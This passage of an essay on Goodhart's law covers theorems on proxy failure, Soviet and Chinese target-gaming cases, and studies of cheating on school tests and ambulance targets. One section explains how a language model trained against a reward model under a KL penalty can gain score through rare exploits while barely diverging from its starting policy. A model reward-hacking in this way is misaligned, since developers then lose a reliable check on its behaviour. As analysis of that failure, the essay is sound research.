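The negative correlation can arise even when the errors are independent of G. Suppose the threshold is 10 and the tail index is 3. A plan with G = 1 needs a discrepancy of at least 9 to pass, and a plan with G = 0 needs at least 10. With this tail, discrepancies above x average 1.5x. The plans that pass with G = 1 therefore score 1 + 13.5 = 14.5 on average, and those with G = 0 score 15. Among plans that pass a high threshold, the worse ones score slightly higher on average.

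El-Mhamdi and Hoang also estimate how selective a decision-maker can safely be. They suggest that harm can begin once the share selected falls to about √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between the proxy and the goal before selection. With a correlation of 0.99, a decision-maker could safely select down to about the top 14 percent. Selecting the top 1 percent would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

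These figures apply only when the goal is bounded and the discrepancy follows a power law. If they held generally, they would rule out almost every proxy in use. In the planning example, where the correlation is 0.66, the formula would allow no selection at all, yet picking the best of 100 plans works well. In another of the paper's cases, where the goal also has a power-law tail, the formula predicts trouble from about 8 bits of search, but it starts at about 22. Correlation is a poor guide to where trouble starts because it mostly reflects ordinary options, while strong selection depends on extreme ones.

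The tail of the goal's distribution matters as much as the tail of the discrepancy's. When both follow power laws and the goal has the heavier tail, the correlation between proxy and goal among the selected options approaches 1 as selection gets stronger, so the proxy becomes a better guide. This could happen where a few options are vastly better than the rest, since only those options can reach the highest proxy scores.

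El-Mhamdi and Hoang's strangest result concerns a log-normal discrepancy, whose tail is heavier than an exponential but lighter than a power law. In their numerical calculations, as selection strengthened, the expected goal rose, fell, and then rose again to a higher level than before. They could not prove this, and they warn that the numbers may be unreliable. If the result is right, a fall in the goal does not mean that all further selection would be harmful.

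### When the discrepancy depends on the goal

Real discrepancies are seldom independent of the goal. A factory that makes useless goods may have more ways to inflate its output figures than one that makes good ones. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, allow for such links, and they classify cases by where the expected goal ends up:

- In the benign case the goal reaches its maximum, even though its correlation with the proxy disappears. The example with only normal discrepancies is benign.
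- In the weak case the goal stays below some level short of its maximum. The example with serious scoring errors is weak, because G ends at its average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's definition would make it strong, because the correlation turns negative.
- In the strong case the goal falls to its minimum.

If the goal and the discrepancy are jointly normal, dependence between them changes little. When the proxy M is above a high threshold m, the expected goal G is roughly m times the covariance of G and M, divided by the variance of M. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the goal varies more than the discrepancy, which guarantees that this covariance is positive, so the goal keeps rising as selection gets stronger. If the covariance were negative, the goal would fall from the start and mild selection would expose the problem. In both cases, the effect of weak optimization reliably predicts the effect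 of strong optimization.

The outcome is very different in their other case, where the goal is exponential with mean 1 and the discrepancy has a power-law tail but tends to be largest where the goal is smallest. If the smallest possible discrepancy is 1 and the tail index is a, the expected goal when the proxy exceeds a high threshold m is about m⁻ᵃ. At m = 10, that is 0.01 for a = 2 and 0.0001 for a = 4. The expected goal falls faster here when the tail is lighter, because a large discrepancy is then stronger evidence that the goal is close to zero.

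*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows with a short example that light tails are not enough for safety either. Let the goal G be standard normal. The discrepancy is normal with a standard deviation of 2 when G lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. An option can then score very high either because G is very high or because G is ordinary and the discrepancy is large, and the second is far more common. The paper gives the limit of the expected goal as 0. It should be 1, because among the ordinary options, those with G near 1 pass a high threshold most easily. Either way, the expected goal stops improving however strong the selection.

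The harm can even be unlimited. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the discrepancy averages zero and has the same variance at every value of G, so it looks equally harmless for good and bad options, but its tail is slightly heavier for worse ones. As selection gets stronger, the selected options get worse and worse, and the expected value of the goal falls without limit. The construction requires a goal with no lowest value.

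El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a less artificial case, a recommender system whose user gradually comes to prefer whatever it shows. The proxy was the user's estimated satisfaction, but it underestimated how quickly the user's preferences would drift. Across 100,000 randomly generated versions of the algorithm, the proxy and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The version with the highest proxy score, 61,099, scored only 986 on the goal. The best version for the goal scored 56,539 on both, so its proxy score was 7 percent lower but its goal score was 57 times higher. They describe the simulation as suggestive rather than compelling, which is fair, since they chose the drift and the error in the proxy.

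### Why a KL penalty does not guarantee safety

Developers often train a language model to score well on a reward model, a second system that has learned to predict human ratings. To limit the damage from errors in the reward model, they train the language model to maximize the expected proxy score minus a penalty. The penalty is β times the language model's KL divergence from its starting policy, where β sets the penalty's strength. They hope the reward model stays accurate for answers close to those the language model already gives.

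Kwa and colleagues prove that this hope can fail. If the starting policy's scores have a heavy tail, some policy has an arbitrarily high average score and a KL divergence from the starting policy arbitrarily close to zero. They construct it by raising the probability of scores above some high value t to c/t and leaving the starting policy otherwise almost unchanged. This adds at least about c to the average score, because c/t times t is c.

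Suppose the starting policy's score exceeds t with probability t⁻³, and let c = 10. With t = 1,000, the new policy gives an answer scoring above t 1 percent of the time. Its average score rises by about 15, at a divergence of about 0.15 nats, which is less than the 0.19 nats for picking the better of two answers. With t = 1,000,000, the average score rises by the same amount, but the divergence is only about 0.0003 nats. If the starting policy's score instead exceeded t with probability e⁻ᵗ, the divergence would be about 10 nats for either value of t, and the penalty would work as intended.

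Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the goal has a light tail, a policy with almost no divergence from the starting policy achieves almost the same average value of the goal. The extra score therefore comes from the discrepancy between the score and the goal, and the goal itself gains almost nothing.

The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that, under an ordinary penalty, the score and the divergence would both keep growing, which might still improve the goal. They worry more about developers holding the divergence at a fixed value, because they expect a system under that limit to gain more from making rare exploits more extreme than from giving better answers. A system with a maximum answer length has finitely many possible answers, so its scores cannot have a heavy tail in the strict sense. The result still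 matters in practice if a heavy tail describes the scores well over the range that training can reach.

They also prove a reassuring result, that weakening the penalty raises the best policy's score on the goal without limit if the goal and discrepancy are independent, both have light tails, and the goal has no upper limit. The reward models they tested looked light-tailed, so independence is the more doubtful assumption.

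### Failure through scarce resources

A proxy can also fail without random error, if raising the score takes resources from something the proxy omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). In their model, the state of the world is a list of features, each with a lowest possible value, and limited resources prevent all of them from being high at once. True utility increases with every feature, but the proxy counts only some of them.

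If optimization settles on a final state, every feature the proxy omits is at its minimum in that state. Otherwise the optimizer could reduce an omitted feature a little, use the freed resources to increase a measured one, and score higher. This alone does not imply that the final state is bad.

In Neth's example, true utility is happiness, x, plus beauty, y, but the proxy is x alone, so it leaves out any loss of beauty. Under the constraint 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, once all the resources are in use, raising x lowers y at a rate of 2ˣ⁻ʸ units of y per unit of x. This rate is 1 at the best possible state, where x and y are both about 3.32. It rises to 4 when x is 4 and y is 2, and to 19 when x reaches its maximum of about 4.25.

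Even the optimizer that starts from 2 of each and ends slightly ahead loses true utility along the way. It can first use spare resources to raise x to 4, which brings true utility to 6, but raising x by the last quarter point then wipes out nearly all of the gain.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large if the minimum value of some omitted feature is low enough. Their theorem depends on a condition that Neth calls Compactness. It requires that, for every level of utility, the states that reach at least that level within the available resources form a closed and bounded set when the features' minimum values are ignored. Moving far enough in any direction therefore either takes more resources than are available or lowers utility below that level.

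Neth thinks Compactness is too weak because his example satisfies it, yet the optimizer that starts from 2 of each still ends ahead. He also thinks it is too strong because it rules out every utility function that has a floor. If utility can never be negative, for instance, every feasible state has utility of at least zero, and the set of feasible states is unbounded once the minimums are ignored. But rescaling x + y to run from 0 to 1 would not change which states are better than others. Compactness would then fail, although the proxy would go wrong in exactly the same way.

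He proposes two replacements. Minimal Balance requires that in every feasible state with the highest true utility, at least one feature omitted from the proxy is above its minimum. When this condition holds, maximizing the proxy always misses the best state. The example meets the condition from any starting state, and the true utility of its final state is about 2.4 below the maximum.

Actual Balance is his name for the earlier condition that the world would be worse than today if some omitted feature fell to its minimum, whatever else improved. In the example, utility is at most about 4.25 when y = 0, so the condition holds for any starting state with some beauty and total utility above that level. It holds at 3 of each, where the loss is about 1.75, and fails at 2 of each.

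Actual Balance is the more useful condition for judging real plans because it requires only a comparison with the status quo. A critic of a plan to maximize grain deliveries can argue that no amount of delivered grain would make up for losing some specific thing the plan does not count, without having to describe an ideal countryside. Neth argues for the condition on the grounds that the present world is at least somewhat well-rounded, which is plausible but will not be true of every starting point.

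Search strength matters little in this model, because an optimizer reaches the bad state by moving enough resources. The model therefore gives no reason to expect that comparing only a few plans protected state planners.

### Can anyone locate the breaking point in advance?

*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that nobody can know beforehand how far a proxy can be optimized before it fails. Developers cannot express the true goal as a formula, so they cannot know the tail of the discrepancy between the proxy and the goal, and that tail determines the kind of failure. The paper treats strong failure as a plausible default for general-purpose AI and concludes that developers need a limit on optimization.

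People can learn something about the tail without a formula for what makes an option good, because they can still judge individual options and see the proxy scores. In the planning example, an office that scored 10,000 plans would find about ten scores of roughly 10 or more, while ordinary plans would reach only about 5.4. It would therefore have good reason to suspect the proxy before adopting any plan. If it also knew that G was standard normal and independent of the discrepancy, it could calculate the average G above every threshold from the proxy scores alone and find the breaking point. Kwa and colleagues similarly take light-tailed scores as a strong indication of light-tailed error.

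These methods are only as reliable as their samples and assumptions. An office that scored 500 plans would have a 61 percent chance of seeing no serious error. More generally, a sample of n options reveals little about failures much rarer than one in n. Someone also has to judge the options directly to learn whether large discrepancies go with bad options, because proxy scores alone cannot show this. Training changes which options a system produces, so a sample from the starting policy may not resemble the system's later options.

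A narrower version of the claim is right. Developers cannot use tests under weak optimization to predict where a proxy will fail under much stronger optimization unless they also make assumptions about the tail and about dependence. But they can often score many more options than they act on, and look for failures among all the options they score.

The claim that strong failure is the default has less support. The paper acknowledges that the theorems cover only specific families of distributions. Its argument is that a proxy for complex human preferences leaves many features unconstrained, so the discrepancy between proxy and goal can grow in many directions. That makes large discrepancies likely, but it does not show how heavy the discrepancy's tail is compared with the goal's, or whether large discrepancies occur in bad options.

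### Which assumptions make failure worse in kind

Failure gets worse in kind if extra selection begins to harm a goal that it used to help. This never happens when the proxy's errors are normal and independent of the goal. A stronger optimizer then only falls further short of what it could have achieved. If the errors have a sufficiently heavy tail, extra selection does begin to harm the goal, which supports the argument that proxies that looked sound under planners could fail under AI systems. But independent errors only return the goal to its average. People end up worse off than before only if the errors favour bad options or the optimizer can take resources from whatever the proxy omits, and the harm can be unlimited only if the goal also has no lower bound.

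Most of these theorems, like Neth's, describe the long run and rarely show when the trouble starts. El-Mhamdi and Hoang mostly describe what happens as the surviving share of options goes to zero, and the turning point varies greatly between cases, from about 7 bits of search in the planning example to about 22 bits in their case of two power laws. A ministry that compares eight plans (3 bits) would reach neither turning point. A system that compares a million options (about 20 bits) would be far past the first but still short of the second.

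## Historical cases in which a target was pushed to an extreme

The argument that planners were weak optimizers assumes their indicators stayed near familiar values, but some did not. Soviet whaling fleets multiplied their catch within a few years. Officials in the Russian farming region of Riazan and in China during the Great Leap Forward reported far more food than their farms had ever produced. German scientific forestry, the opening example in Scott's book, is a slower and less certain case.

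| Case | Indicator | Change in the indicator | Did real output rise? | Goodhart effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German forestry | Timber yield | Rose with the first planting, by an uncertain amount | Yes, at first | Extremal |
| Riazan, 1959 | Meat delivered to the state | From 48,400 to 150,000 tons in a year | Only to about 60,000 tons | Adversarial and causal |
| Soviet whaling | Weight of whales caught | One fleet went from 386 whales in 1947 to about 5,900 in 1958–59 | Yes | Causal and adversarial |
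| Great Leap Forward, 1958 | Reported grain harvest | From 195 to 375 million tonnes in a year | Only to about 200 million tonnes | Adversarial |

### German forestry

In the eighteenth century, state foresters in Prussia and Saxony began to replace mixed woods with even rows of Norway spruce. They wanted a steady income from timber, and spruce gave the most timber per year. The first planting grew very well. But according to Slate Star Codex's summary of James Scott's account, villagers lost the wild game and medicinal herbs they had relied on, disease and fire spread easily through the identical trees, and after a generation the spruces grew stunted.

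Scott takes his figure for the decline from the forester Richard Plochmann, who estimated that two or three generations of pure spruce cut production by 20 to 30 percent. The first spruces grew on soil that the old mixed forest had built up over centuries, which later plantings lacked. This is an extremal failure because the foresters had created a kind of forest in which good early growth no longer implied good growth later. A spruce stand takes most of a century to mature, so a forester could measure yields carefully for a whole career without seeing the decline.

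The decline was probably less widespread than retellings suggest. Grazing, heavy felling and the raking of leaf litter had already worn out many German woods, so the spruce did not always replace a healthy forest. In *Forest Stand Growth Dynamics in Central Europe Have Accelerated since 1870*, Pretzsch and colleagues (2014) used some of the world's oldest experimental plots and found that stands of spruce and beech were adding 10 to 30 percent more volume than comparable stands did in 1960. This is evidence against a lasting collapse, but they attribute the faster growth mainly to rising temperatures and longer growing seasons, so it does not show that monoculture is harmless. According to Slate Star Codex, Scott himself more or less concedes that modern timber farms are successful.

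Plochmann's figure is therefore best read as the loss from growing pure spruce on unsuitable land. German foresters were arguing for mixed stands by the 1880s, yet spruce plantations remained common, partly because they were still profitable. If this was a proxy failure, it was slow and expensive but not catastrophic.

### The Riazan meat campaign

Riazan, a region south-east of Moscow, delivered 48,400 tons of meat to the state in 1958, and its plan for 1959 was 51,000. Gorlizki (2013), in *Scandal in Riazan*, uses party archives to explain how the region came to report 150,000 tons.

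At the end of December 1958, the regional party conference pledged 75,000 tons of meat. Within days, an official arrived from Moscow and asked for twice as much, supposedly on behalf of the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who wanted the country to catch up with American production. Aleksei Larionov, the region's party leader, agreed, and *Pravda* put the pledge on its front page. When the campaign fell behind, Larionov called the district secretaries together and had them promise, one after another, to deliver their share. One secretary recalled that nobody asked how they would do it.

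The region announced in December 1959 that it had kept its pledge. Investigators later found that only about 60,000 tons were genuine, which was still 24 percent more than the year before. Officials had found nearly all the rest in three ways:

- They bought 39,500 tons of meat and cattle for 237 million roubles, often outside the region, and delivered it as Riazan's own. This was legal, but it added nothing to the country's food supply.
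- They counted 31,200 tons of cattle that stayed on the farms. A new rule let farms register thin animals and fatten them for later delivery, originally up to a limit of 10,000 tons. Officials counted some of these animals twice and invented others.
- They created at least 16,800 tons through circular sales. Cooperatives sold meat back to the farms, which delivered it again as new meat, with false receipts at each step.

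These methods make Riazan an adversarial failure, but the campaign also did physical damage. A "meat commission" telephoned district officials at night to demand more animals, and took animals from farms and private households. When Larionov's deputy warned that handing over young cattle would destroy the region's reserves, Larionov answered that they had given their word. Gorlizki writes that hundreds of thousands of cattle were slaughtered and that the collective farms owed almost 350 million roubles. The region had pledged 200,000 tons of meat, but production reportedly fell to about 30,000 tons in 1960, well below its level before the campaign.

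The slaughter is a case of causal Goodhart. In an ordinary year, a region that delivered more meat probably had a larger herd. In late 1959, officials raised deliveries by killing the animals that would have produced the next year's meat. Even the genuine 60,000 tons therefore overstated how much the region could produce.

Warnings came before the worst of the slaughter. In the spring of 1959, inspectors found deception on 11 state farms, but Larionov and two colleagues went to Moscow and had the investigation stopped. On 1 October, Riazan was 25,000 tons short of its second 51,000 tons, but 26,300 tons appeared in the next ten days. A senior statistician became suspicious and sent two officials to investigate, but Larionov had them recalled. The fraud came out in the autumn of 1960, after leaks that the region's leaders could no longer suppress. Larionov killed himself that September, on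 the eve of his dismissal.

Gorlizki compares Riazan with Kirov, another farming region competing to lead the meat campaign. Kirov's leader, Aleksandr Pcheliakov, was at least as harsh as Larionov. His region delivered about 97,000 tons in 1959, of which it bought about 37,000 from the population. Yet it counted as delivered only 3,100 tons of cattle that were still on farms, a tenth of Riazan's figure, and fewer than 1,000 tons from false receipts.

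Gorlizki argues that large frauds depend on trust. Circular sales needed farms, shops, accountants and procurement offices to cover for each other. Larionov had protected and promoted the same people for years. Of 18 district secretaries he relied on in 1956, 15 were still in post in May 1960. Pcheliakov, by contrast, replaced 40 district first secretaries in 1954–55 alone, in a region with 42 districts. His officials had little reason to take risks for him, and several investigated false reporting themselves.

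A comparison of two regions suggests that heavy incentive pressure produces extreme false reports only when the people under pressure also have a way to work together. This is not conclusive, because the comparison covers only two regions and they differed in other ways.

### Soviet whaling

The main indicator for Soviet whalers was gross output, the total weight of the whales they caught, and they raised it mainly by killing more whales. *Soviet Illegal Whaling* (Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell, 2011) describes how the targets worked, drawing on industry reports and interviews with former whalers and biologists. The Ministry of Fisheries already used gross output for fish, where the weight of the catch is close to the weight of the product, but most of a whale often went back into the sea.

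Crews calculated a whale's weight from its length, so a rotten carcass counted as much as a fresh one. In 1964 the *Dalniy Vostok* fleet reached 116 percent of its gross target. It produced only 81 percent of its target for food-grade blubber, but 333 percent of its target for one non-food grade.

Whaling crews earned a 25 percent bonus for meeting the target and 60 percent for beating it by a fifth. The following year's target often equalled the current year's output. This ratchet effect gave factory managers a reason to hold back output, but whalers had stronger reasons to exceed their targets. They earned bonuses month by month, competed with other fleets for the largest catch, and could lose well-paid jobs if they did poorly. The *Sovetskaya Rossiya* fleet had a target of 128,500 tons in 1961–62 and produced about 141,900. Its next target was 138,150 tons, and it produced about 154,000.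 If a fleet beat its target by 10 percent every year and each result became the next target, its catch would double in just over seven years.

The Soviet Union added five large factory ships between 1959 and 1963, each with its own group of catcher boats. The new ships allowed whaling to grow much faster, and the Soviet catch of sperm whales in the North Pacific rose from 3,269 in 1961 to 15,205 in 1966. Ivashchenko and Clapham, in *Too Much Is Never Enough*, estimate that Soviet fleets killed about 534,000 whales in all, about 179,000 of which the government left out of its international reports.

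This false reporting had a different purpose from Riazan's. Soviet officials kept the true catch figures for their own use but sent false ones abroad to hide violations of International Whaling Commission (IWC) rules. The Soviet Union reported killing 2,710 humpback whales in the Antarctic but actually killed 48,721.

False figures also misled the IWC. Soviet fleets killed large numbers of undersized female sperm whales in the North Pacific but reported most of them as males. The IWC concluded that whalers were killing too many males. It therefore lowered the minimum legal length from 11.6 to 9.2 metres to shift the hunt towards the smaller females, which were already more depleted than the males.

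Two Soviet fleets killed 25,000 humpbacks in the Antarctic in two seasons, and shore stations in Australia and New Zealand closed for lack of whales. In the North Pacific, Soviet whalers killed 681 right whales, a species already protected because earlier whalers had nearly wiped it out. A recent estimate puts the eastern population at about 30 animals.

People aboard the ships understood what was happening. Scientists with the Antarctic fleets wrote in 1962 that three humpback stocks were almost gone. In 1966, 73 percent of the whales killed by the *Dalniy Vostok* fleet were caught illegally, and the fleet still missed its target. In 1968 it received two telegrams at once, one against illegal catches and one suggesting another 12,000 tons on top of the plan. Inspectors gave the captains strict warnings, and the fleet caught nothing for three days. But officials in Moscow insisted on "unconditional"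 fulfilment of the plan, and the illegal hunting continued.

The depletion of the whales is an example of causal Goodhart, as are windmills that slow the wind. A large catch indicates plentiful whales only while whalers take few enough for the population to recover. Whalers also exploited the measure by counting carcasses they could not use, which is adversarial Goodhart.

The planning system is only part of the explanation, however. Other countries' whalers worked for profit and killed most of the whales taken in the Antarctic. The IWC set its limits too high, and Japan also falsified some of its catch data. A crew that spared a whale could not be sure that another crew would do the same. Whale stocks would probably have fallen sharply even without Soviet targets, though perhaps not so fast. The gross-output target better explains the waste and why fleets kept hunting when legal whales were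 scarce.

Most of the fleets stopped between 1967 and 1979, as whales became scarce and the ships aged. The last stopped in 1987, after the IWC had voted for a moratorium on commercial whaling. Foreign observers joined the fleets in 1972 and ended the large-scale illegal catches, but some illegal catching continued. Hakai Magazine's *Industrial Whaling of the 20th Century Was Worse Than We Thought* reports that Soviet crews illegally killed at least 17 blue whales in the observers' first year. The catcher boats radioed ahead so that the factory ship's crew could distract the observer while others cut up the whale.

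### The Great Leap Forward

In 1958 China's leaders began the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialize the country rapidly while moving peasants into large communes. Local officials competed to report the highest harvests, and each level of government passed inflated figures up to the next. The government claimed a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes for 1958, compared with 195 million the year before, but later reduced the 1958 figure to 200 million.

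Real output then fell to about 170 million tonnes in 1959, partly because the campaign had taken so many workers off the land. The state nevertheless took more grain, raising its share of the harvest from about 25 percent in 1957 to about 40 percent in 1959, although it sold some of this back to the countryside. Estimates of deaths in the famine of 1959–61 range from 16.5 million to 45 million.

James Kung and Shuo Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, asked why some provincial party leaders took much more grain than others. They compared leaders who were full members of the party's Central Committee with those who were only alternate members. Promotion to full membership gave an alternate member far more status and power. A full member could rise further only by entering the Politburo, which had very few places. If leaders took grain to impress their superiors, alternate members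 should have taken more.

Their results fit this prediction. In provinces led by alternate members, excess procurement was about 3 percent higher and the excess death rate was higher by about 1.1 per thousand people. Kung and Chen calculate that rank accounts for about 17 percent of the excess death rate. The party did not assign leaders to provinces at random, so other differences between the provinces may explain part of the gap. The evidence is still unusually useful, because the leaders faced the same national campaign but had different amounts to gain from it.

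Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared (2015) studied how the state decided how much food to take from the countryside in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine*. They found that the food left in the countryside was enough, on average, to have prevented a severe famine if people had shared it evenly. They also found that death rates were higher in regions that grew more food per person, but only during the famine years.

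Their explanation is that the state set its quotas from expected harvests, took a larger share from more productive regions, and could not adjust when harvests fell short. Suppose the state expects one region to grow 300 kilos of grain per person and another to grow 400, and plans to leave 220 kilos in each. The quotas are then 80 and 180 kilos. If both harvests fall 20 percent short of expectations, the first region keeps 160 kilos per person and the more productive one keeps only 140.

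Meng, Qian and Yared estimate that this policy caused between about a third and two-fifths of the famine deaths. The policy matters for the comparison with AI systems because, under it, a forecast that turns out too high can cause starvation even if every official reports honestly. Exaggeration makes the result worse. If leaders in the more productive region had promised 440 kilos, their quota would have been 220 and people would have kept only 100.

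Proxy failure therefore explains only part of the famine. The inflated reports were an adversarial failure, since officials used the indicator to advance or protect their careers. But the state's power to take grain by force allowed a rigid quota system to turn a bad harvest into starvation. The defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticized the campaign in the summer of 1959, and Mao Zedong had him dismissed, which discouraged others from reporting the truth. The famine eased only after the government cut procurement, imported grain and loosened its control of the communes.

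### Why rewarding the highest claim selects for exaggeration

Both food campaigns publicized record results and held them up as models. This selects for exaggeration even when most officials exaggerate only a little.

Suppose 1,000 counties report their harvests. True harvests vary with a standard deviation of 10 percent of the average, and exaggerations vary independently with a standard deviation of 30 percent. If both follow normal distributions, the highest report will typically be just over 100 percent above the average report, but that county's true harvest will be only about 10 percent above the average harvest. Exaggeration accounts for nine-tenths of the top county's lead because it causes most of the variation in reports. If a few officials are willing to invent almost any figure, the exaggerations have a heavy tail, and the top county's true harvest may be no better than average.

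A government that compared very few plans could still search widely among reports in this way, and this search favoured reports that were far from the truth. In one of the best-known claims of 1958, officials in Huanjiang county in southern China reported about 65 tonnes of rice from a fifteenth of a hectare, more than 300 times an ordinary yield. They had moved ripe plants from many other fields onto one plot.

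Selection also shaped the Riazan campaign before it began. Khrushchev chose the region as a model for meat production partly because it had reported a threefold rise in milk production between 1953 and 1958. Gorlizki shows that some of this milk was fictitious and that many of the same officials took part in both frauds. By looking for the best past performer, Khrushchev had found a region with practice in false reporting. Similarly, within Riazan, the party secretary of Sasovo, the district with the largest volume of false meat transactions, became a Hero of Socialist Labour, one of the country's highest honours.

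Publicity then pushed other officials to make larger claims. Kirov had won a national award for agriculture in the second quarter of 1959 but lost it to Riazan in the third. For 1960 Pcheliakov first pledged 130,000 tons of meat, then raised the figure to 180,000 without consulting his colleagues. One of them later said that Kirov could not have reached that total even by slaughtering all its cattle. Pcheliakov said he had found it hard to restrain himself when other regions were promising to triple their plans.

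This kind of competition weakens the ratchet effect, which discouraged factory managers from going far above the plan. A regional leader who reported three times the plan also faced a harder target the next year, but first he received a medal, national fame and the support of the country's leader. For some officials, these rewards outweighed the harder target.

### What case histories cannot show

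In the Astral Codex Ten post *Contra Weyl On Technocracy*, Scott Alexander objects that people remember these cases because they went badly. He complains that critics of planning always discuss the same three failures: Soviet collective farms, Brasília, and Robert Moses's New York projects. He lists other schemes that officials imposed despite strong opposition, including compulsory vaccination, school desegregation and the American interstate highways. He suggests that James Scott's *Seeing Like a State* may be a collection of "man-bites-dog" cases that are interesting because they are rare.

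Most of Alexander's examples, such as school desegregation, do not test a proxy, because nobody was trying to maximize a score. Vaccination best shows that an extreme value of an indicator does not always mean something has gone wrong. Health officials track the share of people vaccinated and try to push it close to 100 percent, and the diseases decline as that share rises.

His objection rules out any estimate of how often targets fail. Nearly all Soviet plan targets are forgotten. Some worked tolerably well, and others failed in small ways that nobody recorded. A list of famous disasters leaves out both, so it makes failure look more common and more severe than it was.

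The objection is weaker against narrower claims. One good example, such as Soviet whaling, is enough to refute the idea that planners' indicators never reached extremes. It also makes sense to look at the worst cases first to learn how bad such failures can get, although the worst recorded case shows only that an outcome at least that bad is possible.

Several things also changed at once in these cases, so nobody can tell from them how the same indicator would have performed with a weaker or stronger optimizer. In Riazan, the target tripled in the same weeks that Moscow increased the pressure and publicity. In China, the government reorganized farming, moved workers into industry and raised procurement within about two years.

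A few comparisons come closer to testing the effect of optimization strength. Kung and Chen's provinces differed in how much their leaders had to gain, while Riazan and Kirov differed in how well officials could collude. In whaling, gross output remained the main indicator while the number of factory ships grew from two to seven, and several whale populations crashed during the expansion. This is roughly what one would expect if stronger optimization turns a tolerable proxy into a destructive one. But the extra ships extended the whalers' reach without making planners compare more alternatives, and search strength did not vary in any of the four histories.

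## Statistical studies of officials working to targets

Schools, hospitals and city governments offer better data than the historical cases. Many offices work to the same indicator, and sometimes the rewards or the monitoring change on a known date while most other things stay the same. Researchers can then estimate how much officials game the indicator, that is, raise it in ways that do not serve the goal.

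### Why a weak incentive can beat a strong one

In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modelled workers who have several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Rewarding the measured tasks may make people work harder, but it also draws effort away from the others. If the employer needs all the tasks done, it may be best to offer a weak reward or none.

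Suppose a teacher spends 4 hours a week on skills that a test covers and 4 hours on skills it leaves out. Pupils need both, so let their benefit be the product of the two numbers. Each time a bonus for test scores increases, the teacher spends two more hours a week on tested skills, one by working an extra hour and the other by taking an hour from untested skills.

| Size of bonus | Hours on tested skills | Hours on untested skills | Benefit to pupils |
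|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 4 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

A small bonus helps and a large one does great harm, but each increase in the bonus adds the same amount of time on tested skills, so nobody could tell from test scores alone where the benefit starts to fall. If the teacher refuses to work longer, both extra hours come out of time spent on untested skills. Even the smallest bonus then cuts the benefit from 16 to 12, so the best bonus is zero.

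The damage in this example grows smoothly as the teacher moves hours between two familiar tasks, and it requires no search. More indicators would help less than one might hope. Bevan and Hood explain in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006) that the model implies serious distortion with either a few good measures or a larger set of poor ones.

Cheating is different, because a person either alters a record or leaves it alone. Suppose that teachers alter answers whenever the reward outweighs the risk and the guilt. If the reward needed to outweigh them is spread evenly from 0 to 100 among 1,000 teachers, each extra unit of reward leads ten more teachers to cheat. The district's cheating rate rises smoothly, although each of those teachers changed abruptly. A smooth average therefore doesn't rule out a change in kind in individual behavior.

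### What happened when the stakes rose

Until 1996, Chicago's public schools used a standardized test mainly to tell parents and teachers how a child was progressing. The district then began putting schools on probation if fewer than 15 percent of their pupils reached national norms in reading. From 1997 it also required pupils in certain grades to reach a minimum score before moving up.

*Rotten Apples* (Jacob and Levitt, 2003) looks for teachers or administrators who cheated on pupils' behalf. Jacob and Levitt had every pupil's answer to every question in grades 3 to 8 from 1993 to 2000, and searched for classes with two oddities. One was a large jump in scores followed by very little progress, or a decline, the next year. The other was a suspicious pattern of answers, such as a block of identical answers from many pupils, or a class that got hard questions right and easy ones wrong. The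 two oddities are almost unrelated in honest classes, so cheating probably occurred in a class with both. Jacob and Levitt estimate that serious cheating occurred in at least 4 to 5 percent of classes each year.

To study incentives, they used a stricter rule that flagged a class in a given subject only if it was in the top 5 percent on both signs. If the signs were unrelated, 0.25 percent of classes would meet this rule by chance, but 1.1 percent did. Among classes one standard deviation below average, the probation policy raised this rate by 0.43 percentage points and the promotion rule raised it by about 0.65. Together, the two effects are about as large as the average rate itself. Classes one standard deviation above average, which were at little risk under either policy, showed no significant change.

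The stakes were mild, since the district did not close and restaff any elementary school on probation during the period, and the promotion rule had no direct effect on teachers' pay. Cheating also depended on opportunity. Teachers who gave the test to their own pupils were about 50 percent more likely to cheat. Cheating was 65 percent less likely in mixed-grade classes, where a teacher would have had to handle two tests with different answers.

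England's ambulance services offer a rarer comparison, because their target stayed the same while the penalties for missing it increased. From 1996 the services were supposed to reach 75 percent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, yet in 1999–2000 some managed only 40 percent. In 2002–03 this became a key target in the government's published "star ratings", and managers of poorly rated services faced public shaming and a higher risk of dismissal. By the end of that year, even the worst service reported nearly 70 percent.

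Some of this improvement was false. Bevan and Hood cite an official inquiry that found evidence of "corrected" response times in a third of ambulance services. The altered records had a spike at eight minutes instead of the usual gradual fall in the number of calls as response times lengthen, which strongly suggests that staff had recorded slightly slower responses as within the limit. Services also had great freedom to decide which calls counted, since the share they classed as life-threatening ranged from under 10 percent to over 50 percent. There were strong allegations that some had moved depots from the countryside to towns, which would bring real gains for urban patients but worsen service for rural ones.

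China's policy on accidental deaths had the same kind of cutoff. From 2004 the central government gave each province yearly ceilings for several kinds of accidental death, and officials who exceeded a ceiling damaged their chances of promotion. Fisman and Wang (2017), in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, found that provinces often reported totals just below the ceiling, with a sharp drop in reports just above it, which suggests that officials manipulated the figures.

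Provinces that also gave city officials safety incentives recorded larger declines in accidental deaths. Some of the decline may have been real, but official death counts cannot show how much. Fisman and Wang found no sign that provinces inflated their counts to get a higher ceiling the next year, although past deaths did affect later ceilings. In this respect the officials differed from Soviet managers who held back output to avoid a harder target.

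In all these cases the reward or penalty depended on crossing a threshold, so officials near it had a much stronger reason to game the target than those far from it. It is therefore hard to give a single rate at which gaming grows with the stakes, because a modest increase can double cheating in one group of offices and leave it unchanged in another.

### How much of the improvement was real

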